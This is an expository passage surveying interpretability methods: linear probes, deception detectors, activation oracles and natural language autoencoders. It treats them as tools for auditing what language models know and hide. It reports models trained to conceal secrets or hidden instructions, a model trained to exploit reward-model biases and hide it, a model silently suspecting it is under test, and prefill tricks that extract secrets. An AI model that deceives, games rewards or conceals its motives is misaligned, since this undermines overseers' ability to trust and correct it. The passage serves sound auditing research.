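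A linear probe is limited in what it can compute, but it can still combine features that the model represents separately. Since a number's value is a weighted sum of its digits, a linear probe can detect whether the number is larger than a given threshold, even if the model never makes that comparison. Likewise, a probe for "red circle" can succeed when the model represents only "red" and "circle".

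### Two facts that the model never joins

Facts about the world raise the same question. Suppose a model can state that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, but gets the wrong answer when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Models often fail at this kind of two-step recall when they can't write out their reasoning. A researcher could read "Texas" from one activation, then use a second reader to look up "Austin", and get the right answer, but the two facts would have been combined outside the model.

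Knowing some facts does not mean knowing everything that follows from them. If it did, everyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic would know every theorem, and anyone looking at a 20-digit number would know whether it is prime. Philosophers call this implication the problem of logical omniscience. But we can know things we have never explicitly thought. Someone who knows that Ana's mother is Ruth and that Ruth lives in Lima may never have thought about where Ana's mother lives, but they would answer at once if asked.

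Whether readable information counts as knowledge seems to depend on how much work remains and who can do it. If the model answers correctly once it is allowed to write "Dallas is in Texas" first, it can draw the conclusion itself, like a person who needs a moment to think. If it still fails, it has two separate facts that only the researcher's probes can combine.

Theories of belief disagree about whether a model that holds two separate facts believes the conclusion that follows from them. Herrmann and Levinstein note that on many accounts, belief requires only the right pattern of behaviour, not an internal representation. On such an account, a model that reliably gets to "Austin" by writing out the steps could count as believing that Austin is the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein look for internal representations instead because a language model's behaviour is less informative than a person's,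 and researchers can inspect its activations completely. By that standard, a model that holds only the two facts does not yet believe the conclusion, because it has no internal representation of Austin as the answer to guide what it does next.

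## Whether linear structure makes a model's knowledge transparent

Researchers who extract concepts from activations often hope to learn what a model knows, including what it doesn't say. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, start from a short version of this hope: a model must represent a secret internally in order to act on it, so someone who can see its activations should be able to find it there. The full argument has five steps:

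1. If a model uses a piece of information later, its later layers must read that information from the activations.
2. Those layers read mostly through linear maps.
3. So information that the model uses is linearly readable at the place where the model uses it.
4. People can find and label the directions that the layers read.
5. Reading those directions tells people what the model knows.

The argument's steps about networks hold up fairly well for single concepts, but its steps about people are harder to defend. The whole argument is weaker when the knowledge combines several concepts.

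### What the layers read

Later layers have only two sources of information, the activations and their own weights, so they must read anything that comes from the text, such as the colour of a circle, from the activations. But facts the model learned in training stay in the weights until some text leads the model to retrieve them, so an activation that contains nothing about Austin is no evidence that the model knows nothing about Austin.

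Cywiński and colleagues met this problem when they asked their models directly for a secret. A model could refuse without recalling the secret, so the activations contained it in only a fraction of the runs. The argument covers only information in use, so an auditor should pick a prompt on which the model needs its secret. Picking such a prompt, however, takes some idea of what the secret is about.

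Layers read linearly because of how transformers are designed. Attention heads and MLP neurons both begin with linear maps, and Garg and colleagues showed that the function *g* adds little to what a neuron can read. The main exception is the attention weight, which depends on the product of a query and a key. A head can therefore check whether the binding labels at "Bob" and "Thailand" match, although neither activation contains the answer by itself.

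Networks can also store information nonlinearly, but Elhage and colleagues point out that one can still describe this storage as linear by using more exotic features. This preserves the claim that networks represent features linearly, but people are unlikely to think of labelling such features.

A layer that reads its input linearly can still compute something that no linear probe can read from that input. Suppose a layer has to make the model say "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. With *x* and *y* equal to 0 or 1, two neurons are enough, because *g*(*x* + *y*) − 2*g*(*x* + *y* − 1) is 1 when exactly one is present and 0 otherwise. Both neurons read *x* + *y* linearly, but no linear probe can read the XOR from the same activation.

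A probe applied one layer later will find a layer's result if the layer writes it along a separate direction. But the layer could instead add the result directly to the direction that makes the word "yes" more likely. The activation would then show what the model is about to output, with no separate record of why. So the argument shows that a layer's inputs are linearly readable, but not whether its results are.

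### What people can label

A probe needs labelled examples, and the labels reflect the researcher's own idea of the concept. The first Othello probes failed because they were trained to distinguish black discs from white, while the network represents discs as "mine" and "yours". A probe trained on too few examples can find directions that mean nothing. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 11 models separate scientific abstracts by subject. It left out economics and quantitative finance because each had fewer than 4,000 abstracts, and some of the models have more dimensions than that.

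Sparse autoencoders find vectors without labelled examples, but the vectors still have to be labelled afterwards, and the dictionary may not include the one that matters. The best check on a probe is to test it on new texts, preferably of a different kind from those used to train it.

Even a correctly labelled direction shows only the value of one concept in one text. Lampinen and colleagues found that the factuality readings they studied reversed during a conversation. A direction that detects a behaviour also need not control it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports this mismatch for deception, and cites an experiment in which the direction for recognising a subject was at right angles to the one for refusing to answer questions about it. Researchers can test for control by changing the activation and checking whether the model's answers change as expected,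 but for beliefs it is harder to say which answers to expect, as Herrmann and Levinstein pointed out.

### Fifty million pairs

A researcher who probes for 10,000 single concepts needs 10,000 probe vectors. Applying them all to one activation with 4,096 entries takes about 41 million multiplications, roughly half a percent of what a model with eight billion parameters performs for each token. The same concepts form about 50 million pairs. A separate probe for each pair would take about 205 billion multiplications, around 25 times as many as the model itself performs, and training the probes on only 100 examples per pair would require five billion examples. There are twice as many pairs if order matters, as in "dogs chase cats", and about 167 billion triples even if order is ignored.

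A program can combine the readings for "red" and "circle" with very little computation, so researchers don't need a probe for every pair of concepts. But the model itself may never have combined the two. Even with propositional probes, which compare the model's binding labels, the researchers' program does the pairing.

A model can't represent every pair either. If 10 of the 10,000 concepts are active, so are 45 pairs. With the coin-flip recipe from Garg and colleagues and an error of at most 0.5, representing the concepts takes about 15,000 dimensions and representing the pairs takes about 570,000. The recipe is built for the worst case, and real pairs may be easier, but no current model has close to 570,000 dimensions. The number of neurons is also a limit. GPT-3 has about 4.7 million, so at one neuron per pair it could compute less than a tenth of the 50 million pairs. A model can therefore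 compute only some of the pairs, and a researcher doesn't know in advance which ones.

Chained facts are even harder, because nobody can list all the conclusions a model might draw. The Jacobian lens needs no such list, but it can show only steps the model has formed. If a model never infers Austin from Dallas, a reading method that outputs "Austin" has made the inference itself. The more a method can compute, the more often this can happen, and current methods range from a single dot product to a complete language model.

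### Linear probes for deception

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on models that had instructions to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes in scenarios such as insider trading, where a model may deceive without any instruction to do so. They built several versions:

- One takes true scientific statements, puts each after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest, and learns to tell the two sets of activations apart.
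- Another uses short role-play scenes in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive someone.
- A third uses one question, "Are you being deceptive?", and takes the difference between the activations at the answers "Yes" and "No".

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, put these three and five other probes through a harder test. They had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 answers. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if it fitted the character.

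In the first version of the test, the true answers came from the plain assistant and the false ones from the character, so a probe could succeed by recognising the character's instructions. In the second, the researchers pasted both answers after the same character instructions. They also built tests in which truth conflicted with another property. In one, the model is told to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to score "(13)", which is right but breaks the formatting rule, above "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false answers above true ones.

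| Training examples for the probe | True and false answers under different instructions | Both under the character's instructions | True answer breaks a formatting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill: honest or dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill: role-play scenes | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Goldowsky-Dill: "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
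| Plain true and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

An AUROC of 0.105 is about as far from chance as one of 0.895, so a probe that scores this low has still found a definite concept in the activations. That concept is closer to "this answer follows the instructions" than to "this answer is true". Most of these probes therefore do detect a concept that the model has formed, but the label is wrong. The two concepts go together in honest training data, so the difference could not have shown up there.

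The new probe is also linear. Its training data adds questions on which the instructions demand the wrong answer, so that the true answer and the obedient one differ. Perfect scores on the formatting test are expected after such training, but the 0.976 on characters, which were not in the training data, is real progress. Other properties may still mislead the new probe. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three tests for misleading properties but only 0.171 on the characters, so some other property must be misleading it. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single questions, not long conversations.

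It is unclear whether models have a single concept of deception that a probe could read. In Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, a single probe for every kind of deception raised the AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind with hindsight raised it by 0.108. The wording of the training instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes for five kinds of truth worked on one another's examples but missed sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on what the paper calls expectation-inverted lies got an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth.

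Training on all the kinds together gave high scores everywhere, so a single direction works for all of them. That direction could represent a general concept of truth, or it could be a weighted sum of several narrower concepts, in which case the probe has done some of the combining. A more flexible probe makes this harder to settle. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares linear and nonlinear probes to test the hypothesis that detecting deception requires nonlinear ones. If a nonlinear probe does better, it would still be unclear whether the model or the probe had combined the signals.

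### Probes as guards in a running service

To block harmful requests, a developer needs much less than a full view of what a model knows. Saglam and colleagues found that harmless, harmful and adversarially disguised requests form separate clusters in the activations of models with safety training. They then trained a small neural network on the last layer's activations to recognise a request's intent, and it was right 96.7% of the time. It more than halved harmful responses to disguised requests and did much better on them than filters that read only the text, such as Llama Guard 3 8B, with little effect on ordinary use.

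Saglam and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, and a live service would be a harder setting. If the guard wrongly flagged 3.3% of harmless requests, that would be 33,000 in every million, which could easily outnumber the harmful ones. The clusters were linearly separable, so the model's representations probably already contained most of the distinction, though a nonlinear guard can add to it. Whether the distinction comes from the model or the guard hardly matters for blocking requests, but it would matter if someone used the guard's verdict as evidence that the model *knew* a request was harmful.

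### Models with a secret to keep

Audits of models with a planted secret test the hopeful argument more directly, because the researchers know the right answer. Cywiński and colleagues trained three families of models that use a piece of knowledge and deny having it:

- The Taboo models give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", and never say it.
- The user-gender models give advice that fits a man or a woman, and deny knowing which the user is.
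- The hidden-instruction model receives a second instruction in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. It follows the instruction without revealing it.

The auditor, a smaller language model, was told what kind of secret to look for and had to guess it, with or without information from the activations. This information came from the logit lens, as a list of words, or from a sparse autoencoder, as descriptions of active features. On ordinary requests, both clearly raised the auditor's success rate in most settings. The same kind of information from a copy of the model without the secret mostly didn't help, which is good evidence that these tools detect something that came from training on the secret.

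When models were asked directly about the secret, prompting tricks worked better than reading activations. One trick was to begin the model's reply with "My secret is:" and let it continue. Such prompts exposed the gender and the hidden instruction more than 90% of the time, while reading activations gave smaller improvements. Hardly anything worked on the Taboo models, partly because a model can refuse without recalling the word.

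The readings are simple, but the auditor has to interpret them. When the lens shows words that people associate with women, for example, the auditor concludes that the user is female. The readings can also mislead, since one method sometimes produced words for both genders. Reading the activations worked better in an earlier draft of the paper, because the models had been trained on little besides the secret, which biased their activations towards it. When Cywiński and colleagues mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat, much of the advantage disappeared for the Taboo model. They point out that secrets that arise in ordinary training may be even more spread out.

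### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, replaced the fixed reader with a language model that answers questions about activations:

1. Run the target model on a text and save some of its activations.
2. Give the oracle a prompt with one placeholder token for each saved activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. After the oracle's second layer, add each saved activation *v* to the activation *h* at its placeholder, rescaled to the same length: *h*′ = *h* + |*h*| · *v*/|*v*|.
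4. Let the oracle write its answer.

The oracle receives only the direction of each activation, not its length. It is a copy of the target model trained further, on about a million examples for the open models. These include questions about the target's instructions, yes-or-no questions about the text, and questions about which words come just before or after the saved activations.

None of the oracles' training examples came from a model with a secret. Even so, the oracles named the Taboo word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations, and identified the hidden instruction 59% of the time, against 52%. The best oracles matched or beat every other method, including prompting methods, on three of four auditing tasks.

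An oracle can answer a question from its own knowledge instead of from the activations it is given. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested describers of this type on questions such as which currency a country uses. A trained describer that saw only the activations from Llama 3.1 8B was right 64% of the time. The same model was also right 64% of the time when given the original text instead. For a second model, Ministral, accuracy was 68% with the text alone and 61% with the activations.

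In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations, then answered the questions from the reconstruction. On most kinds of question, this worked about as well as using the describer. They also built cases in which the describer knew facts that the target did not, and the describer answered from its own knowledge. In the first test, the describer may therefore have read only "Japan" from the activations and supplied the yen itself.

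Recovering the Taboo word is good evidence that the oracle read it from the activations, because neither the prompt nor the oracle's training contained the word. The oracle might still have inferred "tree" from activations that represent leaves and shade. Recovering the Base64 instruction is weaker evidence, because the instruction was in the prompt and Llama 3.3 70B could already decode some Base64 without extra training. An oracle built from the same model could recover the coded text and decode it itself. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that the oracle and its target share all their weights except for two small sets of adjustments, so they have nearly the same knowledge.

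Comparisons with probes have a similar difficulty. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compared an oracle with a probe on models that deny a hidden goal, and warns that the comparison isn't like for like. The oracle received activations from all 64 layers at every position, while the probe read six layers over the last exchange.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to make activation oracles give fewer made-up and vague answers. They trained on questions about how a chain of reasoning would continue, which are hard to answer from the text so far but may be easier to answer from the activations. They also supplied activations from five neighbouring layers and strengthened the added vectors. The score rose from 0.244 to 0.435 on a benchmark where guessing scores zero. They call the gains in capability marginal, though the answers are more specific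 and easier to use.

Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "No" to every question. One scored 50% on a yes-or-no test for flattery, but its AUROC was 0.83 when they compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". On the Taboo words, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time from a single activation. When they kept only the answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 19.4% of the cases remained, and 94.3% of those were right. Oracles given extra training on narrow tasks never did better than simple linear probes. The researchers recommend oracles for open-ended questions, such as why a model abandoned a line of reasoning.

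If an oracle doesn't report a concept, that is only weak evidence that the concept is absent from the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that can miss concepts present in the activation because of how they were trained.

### Describing an activation so that another model can rebuild it

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by using two copies of the target model. One copy, the describer, writes a few short paragraphs about an activation. The other rebuilds the activation from those paragraphs alone, and the describer's reward is higher the closer the result is to the original. The rebuilt activations accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. The reward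 doesn't require the text to be readable or true. The text stays readable mainly because training begins with summaries that another model wrote.

Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. On 10 of 16 tests, the descriptions suggested in more than 5% of transcripts that the model thought it was being tested. On seven of those 10, the model never wrote that it thought so. The same measure flagged two of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests. Adding a direction for being tested to the activations made the descriptions mention tests more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. This supports the view that the describer reads a concept the model has formed, but it doesn't show that the percentages measure how strongly the model suspects a test.

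Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited descriptions. They asked for an odd number while the model's instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always answered with an even one without mentioning the reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation at one token. This made odd answers much more common than adding a random vector did. But the behaviour was fragile and didn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public service.

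Their hardest test was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive. Colleagues had trained it on documents about an invented study that listed 52 biases in the systems that score a model's answers, and had then trained it to exploit 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. Sparse autoencoders found features for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connects them. The descriptions sometimes named the invented study. An automated auditor that used them could find the motive without seeing any training data, which had not been reliably possible with the earlier tools.

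That result is useful to an auditor wherever the describer got its information, but it is weaker evidence about what the activations contain. The describer started as a copy of the misbehaving model, so its weights already contained the invented study. It could have recognised a chocolate recipe and supplied the rest from memory, as the capital-city reader could supply "Austin". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a describer could in principle infer more than the activation contains, and they expect linear probes and sparse autoencoders to be less prone to this. Describing one activation also takes about 500 tokens, so nobody could run the describer on every token of a training run, while probes might scale that far.

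Natural-language descriptions of activations often include false claims about the text, and general themes are more reliable than names and quotations. Rebuilding the activation from a description is a poor check on individual claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared true descriptions of activations with descriptions of other activations, and the true one gave the better reconstruction in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a description with one, two or four false claims, the true one did better in only 56% to 64% of comparisons.

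*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accounts for this by separating the test of whether a description can be used to rebuild an activation from the test of whether its claims are true. Suppose a description states that the text concerns Dallas and that the model is working out the capital of Texas. If "Dallas" is enough to rebuild the activation, the second claim can be false without making the reconstruction worse. Replacing the Texas features with California's, as Lindsey and colleagues did, tests the second claim. An easier check is to fit a new linear probe for the claim, which is the test *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses to decide whether an activation contains it. That check suits single concepts better than conclusions, which may not be represented by a direction.

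Changes to the training help somewhat. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) rewards a description for fitting the whole range of activations that could have produced it, not just one. Across three families of models, this kept the gains in useful information and slowed the growth of false claims. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) lets the describer use several layers and positions and reduces its false claims. Its tests measure whether descriptions reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint misled the model, or catch a silent fabrication. All the scores improved early in training, but some got worse with longer training.
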